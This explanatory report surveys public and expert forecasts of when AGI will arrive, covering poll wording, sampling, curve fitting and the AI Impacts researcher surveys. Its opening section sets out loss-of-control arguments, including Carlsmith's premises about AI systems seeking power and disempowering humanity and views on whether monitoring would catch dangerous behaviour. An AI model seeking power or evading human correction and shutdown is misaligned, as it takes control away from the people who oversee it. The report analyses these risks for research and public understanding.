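# What the public and researchers believe about when AGI will arrive and whether AI companies mean to build it

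## The beliefs that make loss of control seem possible

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Some researchers think it could end in human extinction, while others think it will never happen. Warnings about it usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all mental work. People's existing beliefs about AGI strongly influence whether they find these warnings sensible or silly.

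The argument behind the warnings has five premises:

1. It is possible to build AGI.
2. Someone could build it within a span of time that people care about, such as their own lives or their children's.
3. Someone is trying to build it.
4. Such systems may be hard to control.
5. Efforts to control them may fail.

Surveys and company documents are mostly evidence about how soon people expect AGI, whether AI companies mean to build it, and whether people believe those companies. The two premises about control are relevant here because doubts about the date or the companies can lead people to doubt those premises too.

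Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a stricter version with six premises about what happens by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would gain them, and outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy these systems. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability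 that all six are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Carlsmith's version relies on there being incentives to build these systems, while the shorter, five-premise argument relies on someone trying to build them. Carlsmith also says the main arguments do not depend on any particular date. An early date would make the problem urgent and today's systems better evidence about the dangerous ones, but a late date would not refute the arguments.

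Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities multiply. (For this calculation, the last two premises lose their "may" and become the claims that AGI is hard to control and that the efforts fail.) Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the steps before it hold, ends at about 33% for all five. If they lower any one step to 10%, the total drops to about 4%. That figure applies only to this route, not to every way that AI could go wrong.

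People can easily accept one premise and reject the next, because the premises rest on different kinds of evidence. The human brain is a good reason to think general intelligence is physically possible, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive, which depends on research and money. Deciding whether a company means what it says requires judging people, as voters judge politicians. So someone can consistently think that AGI is possible but centuries off, or that the companies are sincere but deluded. Experts also reject the argument at different steps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 specialists, describes one group of sceptics who reject an early step, holding that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and another who reject the last step because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

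### What the terms mean

AGI has several definitions. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it by performance at most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, uses a similar definition. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has used a more demanding one, a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

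*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI, which it defines as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and only a score of 100% is AGI. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

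*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that humans are the wrong standard for AGI because human cognition is not general, and that a definition barely counts as one if nobody can measure it. The objection has some theoretical force, but it matters less for surveys, since respondents will compare machines with people whether or not human cognition is general.

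Several surveys of researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which has had more than one definition. Sarma and colleagues give an early definition, that machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and a later one, that machines outperform humans at every task. A survey of the American public used a definition between these two, that machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. These definitions differ enough that two HLMI forecasts are comparable only if they use the same one.

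Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. In some polls, the term is "superhuman AI". Carlsmith explains the related phrase "more intelligent than humans" as being better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. Carlsmith thinks intelligence can be compared even though it has many dimensions, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

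### A hard case

Suppose a system beats professionals at most office work but cannot run a business for a year. Is it AGI?

The case is only slightly hypothetical. GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional. The best models now match or beat the professional in most comparisons. But these are one-shot assignments, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* pointed out, so they don't test how a model handles the consequences of decisions made a month earlier.

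In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers who try to cheat it, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The top model in the benchmark's table, GPT-6 Astra, finished with about $15,500 on average. So a leading model can run a business for a year, at least in simulation, but not very well. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach roughly $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

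AI models have done worse at running real businesses. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran 15 small businesses they had devised themselves, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the trial lasted only 77 hours. Plenty of sound human businesses would also be losing money by then. An older model ran a Stockholm café for longer. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the AI manager secured permits and opened accounts with wholesalers, but then ordered too much bread on some days, none in time on others, and 3,000 rubber gloves. A member of Andon Labs' staff said this happened because the model had no record of old orders once they dropped out of the text it could hold at one time.

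The answer to the question depends on the definition.

| Standard for AGI or HLMI | Does the hypothetical system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | Probably, if office work makes up most of the value |
| Most professions, as well as a typical human | Doubtful: many are physical, and many need continuity over months |
| Every task, better than humans | No |
| All ten abilities of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, if the failure comes from a missing ability such as memory |
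| Nearly all mental work, at a skilled human's level | Arguable: it turns on how much of mental work is long-running management |

On the ten-ability test, a system with full marks on everything except memory storage would score 90% and still not be AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that an uneven system fails, because the definition requires parity in every ability. The looser economic standard is also hard to apply. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for that model, which left it unclear whether the model met OpenAI's own definition.

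Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. If a pollster asks them about "AGI" without defining it, they will seem to disagree about the technology.

Whether a system counts as AGI may also matter less to loss of control than it seems to. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that excel at some tasks that bring power, not at nearly everything, and Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI on any definition. A model that fails at running a shop could still be very good at breaking into computers. Poor long-term planning would be some reassurance, but only about dangers that require long plans.

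### Timelines, and what it means to lose control

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist, often given as the year by which it is 50% likely. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events a timeline might forecast: the first system with the capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that made it; products and workplaces use it widely; and it measurably changes the economy or society. The gaps between these events vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

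Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the outcome must be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They name three conditions: the systems are capable of undermining control, they tend to use their capabilities that way, and people deploy them where they have the access to do harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that wording, a company that spent a day unable to shut down a model would have lost control of it, even if it fully regained control the next morning.

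*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, humans can lose control by degrees, to AI far below superintelligence, and without any AI gaining control of anything, for example through a disrupted food supply. This helpfully corrects the idea that only a machine takeover counts, but the definition is too broad for polling. It implies that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time, and a respondent could agree with that without agreeing that AI might escape human command for good.

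### Four beliefs that are easy to confuse

A person may believe that AGI is possible, that it is near, that AI companies want to build it, or that they will succeed. Believing that AGI is near or that companies will succeed implies believing that it is possible, but otherwise almost any combination of these beliefs makes sense. Companies may want to build AGI and fail, or they may build it without much wanting to, by making each product a little more capable than the last. AGI could also be near because a government project is about to produce it. And someone who believes that companies will succeed may expect it to take five years or eighty.

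Of these beliefs, only the one about what companies want concerns motives. Several companies say that building AGI is a goal, but a listener may take this as a plan, a sales pitch or a bid for investment.

Survey questions often combine several beliefs. Asked "How likely is it that AI companies will develop AGI by 2035?", one respondent might answer "unlikely" because they believe machines can never think, another because they expect AGI later than 2035, and a third because they believe the companies care only about selling chatbots. The pollster records the same answer for all three, though they share no other belief about AI.

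### How a poll measures a belief

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what a whole population believes. In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection; the pollster might, for example, draw home addresses by lot and write to them. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, who usually sign up online for small rewards. The pollster draws a sample from this pool and then weights the answers to match the population. If people over 65 are half as common in the sample as in the country, each of their answers counts twice. Weighting corrects only imbalances that the pollster thinks of and can measure. Volunteers may well use AI more than other people of the same age and education, and weighting by age and education would not correct for that. Surveys of experts have a similar weakness, since people who choose to study AI, or who reply to the survey,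 may be unusually hopeful about it.

The margin of error is how far chance in who gets sampled is likely to move a result. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 200 it is about 7, so differences between, say, young men and young women are often due to chance. Weighting generally widens the margin. Opt-in polls often report a margin too, but theirs assumes that the weighted volunteers behave like a random sample. In both cases the margin covers only sampling chance, not errors such as those caused by a misleading question, which a bigger sample would not fix.

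What people read before the question also matters. Someone who has never heard of AGI needs a definition to answer, and the definition itself gives them information. A pollster who adds a sentence about experts' fears, or about cures for diseases, is measuring what people think after reading it, which is legitimate if the pollster says so. The best check is to show the sentence to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers.

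Finally, some respondents tend to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. More people will probably agree that "AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than people" than would choose that view if asked which of two opposed views is closer to their own. Researchers can detect acquiescence by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample. Suppose 60% of one half agreed that the companies are trying, and 55% of the other half agreed that they are not. Since the two halves differ only by chance, at least 15% of people would have agreed with both statements.

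## When the public expects AGI, and how firm the answers are

In three surveys between 2018 and 2025, Americans who were asked when AGI or something like it would arrive typically said within about ten years. In the latest survey, roughly half expected it within two. Other questions get very different answers. Most Swedes say that AI will never do every job as well as humans, and Americans who rate AI at particular jobs expect it to be only slightly better in ten years than it is today. Some of these answers are probably not firm.

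### Polls that ask for a date

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years (*High-level machine intelligence*, 2019). HLMI meant machines that beat the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks, except work that law or custom reserves for humans, such as sitting on a jury. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Answers for 2028 varied a lot, with a quarter of respondents giving 30% or less and a quarter giving 70% or more.

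Zhang and Dafoe also gave a single date, a 50% chance by 2026. That date needs some explaining, because they never asked anyone about 2026. They borrowed a method from a survey of AI researchers. For each respondent *i*, they found the gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for waiting times) whose cumulative curve *Fᵢ* came closest to the three answers, by minimising

(*Fᵢ*(10) − *p*₁₀)² + (*Fᵢ*(20) − *p*₂₀)² + (*Fᵢ*(50) − *p*₅₀)²

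where *p*₁₀ is the probability that the respondent gave for ten years, and so on. Then they averaged all the curves and read off the year in which the average reached 50%.

A rough version of the calculation uses a gamma curve with a shape of 0.5 and a scale of 36.6 years. It gives 54% after 10 years, 70% after 20 and 90% after 50, which is close to the median answers, and reaches 50% after a little over eight years, in 2026. But the curve gives an 18% chance that HLMI arrives within the first year, and probably few respondents in 2018 believed that. Gamma curves also always climb towards 100%, so they can't represent the view that HLMI will never exist. The median answer of 54% by 2028 is the better figure to quote because it is closer to what people said.

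Now that 2026 is nearly over, the forecast looks wrong if we take the definition literally. "Almost all" economically relevant tasks must include a lot of cleaning, nursing and building, which machines mostly can't do, and AI models have been poor at running real shops and cafés. But the standard was the median person, not the median professional, and the median person can't write software or translate Polish. The best models now match or beat professionals on most one-off office assignments, so they far outperform the median person at a large share of mental work. One failure also doesn't refute a 50% forecast, since half of them should fail.

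The public's forecast looks much less foolish today than it did beside 2061, the date AI researchers gave in a 2016 survey, though for a stricter definition. This doesn't show that the public knew something the researchers didn't, because a respondent with no idea might well say "about 50%" to any question about the next ten years, and the median answer was 54%.

Respondents also seem to have paid little attention to the exact definition. In a 2017 pilot on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, Zhang and Dafoe asked about AI that completes tasks and makes decisions as successfully as the average human. This is if anything an easier standard than the one they used in 2018, but respondents gave it lower probabilities of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. The samples were different, so the comparison is loose. In another survey that Zhang and Dafoe cite, readers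 of a news article about AI gave a median date of 2039 for a 50% chance of HLMI, later than the American public but still decades before the experts.

The dates were earlier still in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, surveyed 1,099 American adults for the Sentience Institute, a research group that tracks how people regard AI. The median forecasts were two years to AGI, five to human-level AI and five to superintelligence. Two design choices affect these numbers. The researchers left all three terms undefined because they wanted people's reactions to the words themselves, and the medians exclude everyone who answered "never". If, say, 30% of people had answered "never" for AGI, only 35% of the whole sample would have expected it within two years.

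The order of the dates is odd too. On most definitions, AGI is at least as capable as human-level AI, so it shouldn't arrive three years sooner, and superintelligence should arrive after both. The most likely explanation is that many respondents didn't know the terms. Someone who has never seen the abbreviation "AGI" may think it means a kind of AI that already exists. The two years ended in mid-2025, and GPT-5, a leading model of that year, still scored well below the maximum on the ten-ability test of AGI.

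The latest dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute, which tries to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, published a poll of 2,000 American adults from September and October 2025. It found that 49% expected "expert-level AI" within two years and 49% expected "superhuman AI" within five. These deadlines fall in late 2027 and late 2030, so it is too early to check the forecasts. Respondents could also answer that the technology already exists, and the 49% presumably includes those who did.

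Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own report, defines expert-level AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Its examples include doing original research from start to finish, diagnosing and treating patients as well as specialists, and carrying out business plans that last several years. That is a demanding version of AGI. The report uses "superhuman AI" to mean much the same as superintelligence.

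### What respondents read before giving those dates

The Future of Life Institute's poll gave respondents other information along with the definitions. They read that several companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, were actively working to develop expert-level AI. They also read that Meta and OpenAI had said they intend to build superhuman AI, and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Both descriptions ended with a statement that the technology was controversial, and that its proponents see large benefits while its critics see serious risks.

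So anyone who had thought that AI companies only wanted to sell chatbots learned otherwise just before giving a date. This makes the poll a poor guide to when people expect AGI without a briefing, and it doesn't measure whether they already believed that the companies mean to build it. Bryson Gillette reported no comparison with people who hadn't read the text.

But the text probably didn't create the early dates by itself. Americans had also given early dates in 2018 and 2023, when the questions came without such a briefing. And the 2025 respondents clearly didn't accept everything they read. According to Bryson Gillette, few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers expect this, and the text's effect should have been strongest on that question.

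The text may have had more effect on how many people said "never". Very few did, for either kind of AI. It must be harder to say that a technology will never exist right after reading that Google is working on it.

### A poll that asked whether before when

Few polls outside the United States ask for dates, but there is a good one from Sweden. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults between June and October 2024, and 1,026 took part. The researchers first asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and then asked only those who said it would for a date.

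Of those who answered, 72% said it would never happen, and about 13% expected it within ten years. Answers were similar for superintelligent machines beyond human control, with 66% saying never and about 10% expecting them within ten years.

In the paper's table, 28% of Swedes thought that AI would match humans at all jobs. Nearly half of that group expected it within ten years, and only about a fifth expected it to take more than 20. This doesn't match the paper's abstract, which describes AGI as something Swedes projected to be more than 20 years away. Swedes were divided mainly over whether human-level AI would come at all.

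| Survey | Sample | What respondents dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | 2,000 Americans | HLMI: better than the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks | Median answer: 54% chance by 2028 |
| Pauketat and colleagues, 2023 | 1,099 US adults | AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence, all undefined | Medians of 2, 5 and 5 years, leaving out "never" |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | 1,026 Swedish adults | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 72% never; 13% within ten years |
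| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Expert-level and superhuman AI, defined, with text about companies | 49% within two years; 49% within five |

The gap between Sweden and the United States could be a real difference between the countries, but the questions differ so much that they could explain it on their own. The Swedish question asked about "all types of jobs", which includes hairdressers and priests, and didn't mention that large companies were working on such AI. It also forced a choice between "will" and "will not", with no option for people who were unsure, and about 9% of respondents gave no usable answer. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspected that their wording had made people more sceptical, since AI researchers also give much later dates when a question is about occupations rather than tasks. Three quarters of the sample never replied, and their views on AI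 might differ from those of the people who did.

Surprisingly, more people in the Swedish survey expected uncontrollable superintelligence (34%) than expected AI to do all jobs as well as humans (28%). The two answers are compatible, because a machine could conceivably outwit humanity and still be unable to do some physical jobs, such as cutting hair. But I doubt many Swedes had this in mind, and the rest of the survey suggests a simpler explanation.

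Fors Connolly and colleagues grouped respondents by similar patterns of answers. In the largest group, 47% of the sample, about 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and few expected mass unemployment or serious damage to democracy. In a second group, 42% of the sample, 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and about 70% expected each of the other two harms. So people who expected superintelligence tended to expect the other harms too. Many people may have answered the superintelligence question according to how threatening they find AI, without separately judging what machines will be able to do.

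### "More intelligent than people"

Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people. In total, 54% said that it already was (10%) or that this was very likely (20%) or somewhat likely (24%). Another 27% thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and 19% weren't sure. The margin of error was 3.8 points, too small for sampling chance to explain the gap between 54% and 27%.

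This is useful evidence about whether people think AGI is possible, but almost none about when they expect it, because "eventually" has no deadline. The 54% would include someone who expects AI to overtake humans in 2300.

The belief doesn't seem to have spread, even though AI has improved enormously. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults a similar question in April 2023, in a survey partly modelled on YouGov's polling. It estimated that 67% of the public thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15% thought it not at all likely. The two surveys offered different answer options, so the drop from 67% to 54% over three years may not reflect a real change in opinion.

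Small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 citizens whether AI could currently think better or worse than the average person, and 33% said better, 25% about the same and 29% worse. In April, only 10% had said that AI was already more intelligent than people. AI did not improve enough in three months to explain the difference. Respondents may have thought of the most capable humans when asked about "people" and of someone more ordinary when asked about "the average person". The April question also listed "it already is" among options that were otherwise about likelihoods.

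Answers also depend on the kind of thinking involved. In July, 44% said AI was better than humans at questions requiring factual knowledge and 18% said it was worse. For questions requiring creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. Someone who takes "intelligent" to mean "knows a lot" will therefore give a different answer from someone who takes it to mean "original".

Some of the July answers reflected opinions about politics much more than opinions about AI. For example, 52% said that AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump. Respondents also gave AI a lead of 4 points over the average person, but 13 points over Democrats and 15 over Republicans, mostly because each party's supporters had a low opinion of the other's.

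### Task by task

In the April poll, YouGov also asked more concrete questions. It listed 22 tasks and asked how capable AI was at each, compared with people who do it professionally, and then how capable it would be in a decade. Each respondent saw a random 15 of the 22, so each figure comes from about 750 people and has a margin of error of roughly 4.5 points. The table combines the "much better", "somewhat better" and "about equal" answers.

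| Task | AI at least equal to professionals now | At least equal in ten years | Not sure about ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% | 16% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% | 22% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% | 20% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% | 16% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% | 16% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% | 22% |
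| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% | 19% |

Across the 22 tasks, the average share rises from 37% to 41%. Most of the rises are small enough to be chance, but the share rose for 21 of the 22 tasks, so people probably expect a small improvement. Even for ten years ahead, a majority rated AI at least equal to professionals on only five tasks: translation, software, weather forecasting, personalised recommendations and predicting the stock market.

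The size of the change depends a little on the measure. For running a business, 52% said AI is worse than professionals now, and 44% said it will be worse in ten years. That 8-point drop is twice the rise in the share who rated AI at least equal to professionals, partly because of rounding and partly because slightly more people were unsure. On either measure, the public's expectations for AI in 2036 are mostly the same as its opinion of AI today.

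These answers are very hard to reconcile with the dates in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Its definition of expert-level AI covered research, medicine, law, software, teaching and running a company's strategy for years. An AI that can do all of this can do each part of it, so the share of people who expect expert-level AI by some date should be no larger than the share who expect any one of these abilities by then. But 49% of Americans said in autumn 2025 that they expected expert-level AI within two years, and about six months later only 33% said that AI would be as good as professionals at running a business within ten years. Leaving out the people who weren't sure raises the 33% only to 42%.

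The two polls drew respondents from different pools, but sampling differences alone are unlikely to produce a gap like this. Many Americans would probably have given both answers if asked both questions. If so, a campaigner who says that half the public expects AGI within two years is quoting a real poll result that most likely overstates what people believe. Given the other YouGov result, a sceptic who cites the task questions to show that the public has ruled AGI out would also be going too far.

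### Why the answers don't fit together

Vague terms are the best explanation of why people in 2023 expected AGI before human-level AI, and of why the share who think AI is already smarter than us can be either 10% or 33%. But they can't explain why the answers about specific tasks are so flat, because everyone knows what a task like driving a car is.

Another possibility is that people are guessing. Rethink Priorities warned that because the subject is complicated and new to most people, polls may record "pseudo-opinions" that people make up on the spot when asked. The translation figures look like an example. Hardly anyone can believe that AI will be worse at translation in ten years, so the 3-point fall gives some idea of the noise in the other rows.

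Forecasts about AI consciousness show the same thing on a larger scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports when members of the public thought there would be a 50% chance of an AI with subjective experience, a different question from when AGI will arrive but just as remote from daily life. The median answer was 2050, while the mean was 2179, with a standard deviation of 463 years. Respondents' median confidence in their forecasts was 52%, on a scale where 50% meant "somewhat confident". In 2023, American respondents to a differently worded question had put sentient AI only five years away.

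But the answers do follow patterns. In YouGov's poll, people sensibly put translation and weather forecasting near the top and court judgments and ethical decisions near the bottom. In the Swedish survey, people who expected AI to match humans at all jobs early also tended to expect superintelligence early, with a correlation of 0.70. Some of that correlation may come from people ticking the same box for both questions. Still, it suggests that people have a rough sense of how fast AI is progressing and turn it into a date only when asked.

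The evidence on whether better-informed people have firmer views is mixed. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI could already do, and 86% of high scorers thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, compared with 59% of low scorers. This result is partly circular. Many of the right answers were "already can", so anyone inclined to think highly of AI would have scored well. In the same survey, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less likely to expect expert-level AI (71%) than people who claimed only a basic understanding (76%). In Sweden, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly gave slightly later dates for uncontrollable superintelligence.

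Most Americans don't seem to think that AI has stalled. Doubt about progress is the explanation that would matter most for warnings about loss of control, because people who think AI has stalled have little reason to worry about what it might become. In February 2026, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). In YouGov's April poll, 61% said that AI would affect society a lot and 64% that it would reduce the number of jobs in the country. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities.

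Someone could believe all this and still expect AI's skills to improve only a little. Employers might replace people with AI that does the job worse but costs much less. Customer service may be the clearest example, since only 41% of YouGov's respondents thought AI would be at least as good at it as professionals in ten years. And some people who say AI is advancing too quickly may mean that it keeps appearing in their phones and search results, rather than that it is becoming more capable.

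Some respondents also don't expect AI to come close to professionals at all. Averaged over the 22 tasks, 24% said that AI was much worse than professionals now, and 23% said that it would still be much worse in ten years. The "somewhat worse" share fell from 19% to 15%, which accounts for nearly all of the expected improvement. For complex ethical decisions, the "much worse" share was 36% both for now and for ten years from now. I suspect that this view has little to do with the speed of research.

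Someone who thinks moral judgement requires a human being will give machines the same low score for it in any year. In contrast, the score for driving rose 12 points, the largest increase, perhaps because self-driving taxis have let people see the progress.

The last possible explanation, that many people weren't sure, doesn't account for the flat answers. On average, 20% of people gave that answer about each task, rising to 25% for writing legislation and for predicting the stock market. This lowers every figure in the table, but the changes over a decade are still small when the "not sure" answers are left out. The share who rate AI at least equal to professionals then goes from about 53% now to 59% in ten years for scientific research, and from 36% to 42% for running a business.

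"Not sure" answers averaged 20% for both 2026 and 2036, which is odd because the future should be harder to judge than the present. They probably came mainly from people who felt they didn't know enough about AI, or about the task, to have an opinion. People who had an opinion about today's AI seem to have applied it to 2036 without becoming less sure.

The layout of the questionnaire may have encouraged this. Respondents rated up to 15 tasks for the present, then rated tasks on the same scale for the future, and repeating earlier answers is the quickest way to finish. YouGov could test this by asking half the sample only about the present and the other half only about the future. If the gap between the two halves were much larger than 4 points, the format would explain most of the flatness.

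### Whether people have heard of AGI

Pollsters don't seem to have measured how many people know what AGI means, though many survey questions depend on it. Indirect evidence suggests that most people don't think about it much. Nearly all of the 5,119 American adults in a Pew Research Center survey had heard or read about AI, 48% of them a lot and 48% a little. In December 2022, only 26% had heard a lot. But when Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or something from science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Pew's list of coded answers has no category for AGI or superintelligence, though a few mentions could be among the 16% it filed under "other". AI agents, a frequent topic in the industry, came to mind for less than half of 1%.

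Technical abbreviations are not well known either. In April 2026, YouGov found that 34% of Americans could identify "LLM" as "large language model", the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and that 48% weren't sure. Even among daily AI users, only 41% got it right. In contrast, 45% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, about the same as the year before. "AGI" may be better known than "LLM" because company leaders use it in public so often, but most people probably couldn't define it.

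When a pollster doesn't define AGI, as the Sentience Institute didn't, many people will answer without knowing what the term means. A pollster could measure how much a definition changes the answers by asking people whether they know the term, defining it for everyone, and then reporting the predicted dates separately for those who already knew it and those who had just learned it.

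## When AI researchers and forecasters expect AGI

AI researchers and professional forecasters mostly know what AGI means, but their predicted dates for it are decades apart. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about jobs. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. AI safety leaders said 2033, and two founders of Google DeepMind think some form of AGI is likely before 2030. In the last few years, people who expected slow progress in mathematics and software have mostly been wrong.

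### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that ran them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, it looked for the email addresses of everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and found about 20,000. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 18,459 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent could claim $50. The 2022 survey covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

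AI Impacts defined HLMI strictly, as the point when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Tasks like jury service didn't count, as in Zhang and Dafoe's poll. AI Impacts also told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that researchers' combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2047. The date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains most of the shift. The 2023 survey also included more conferences, but this doesn't seem to be responsible, since researchers from the new and old ones held similar views.

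Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a famous artist's. On average, the dates came forward by one year, though eleven moved later. Part of the reason is that respondents already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so those dates could not move 13 years earlier. Researchers may also have changed their minds about the distant goal more than about the steps towards it.

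### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asked another 774 respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. This group's 50% date was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for every task. In 2022, the 50% date for every occupation was 2164.

This is very odd, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Sarma and colleagues describe the jobs question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay, but AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption in both questions.

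Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list some differences between the questions. Only the tasks question included the assumption that science continues undisturbed. Before the jobs question, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This last step seems the most likely cause, because someone who has just thought of the hardest job for a machine to do will probably give a later date for all jobs. AI Impacts could test this by asking people to name the hardest *task* before they give a date for all tasks.

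The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs appears in the raw answers, before any statistical processing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that, among respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median answer was a 30% chance that machines could do every task within 20 years and a 2% chance that they could do every job.

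Adamczewski also found that the 2047 date has had far more coverage than the 2116 date. Quoting only one of them leaves out the other answer to nearly the same question.

### Turning thousands of answers into one date

The 2047 date was calculated from respondents' answers, not given by any of them. Half of them said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. This difference in format alone doubled the implied time to a 50% chance, from 17 years for answers in years to 34 for answers in probabilities.

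AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Zhang and Dafoe borrowed this method for their poll of Americans.

When people disagree strongly, one more answer can greatly change the date when an average like this reaches 50%. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will do every task in 2040, and another is certain that it will happen in 2200. The average reaches 50% in 2040 and stays there until 2200, so the 50% date is 2040. If a third researcher also says 2200, the average is only 33% from 2040 until 2200, and the 50% date moves to 2200.

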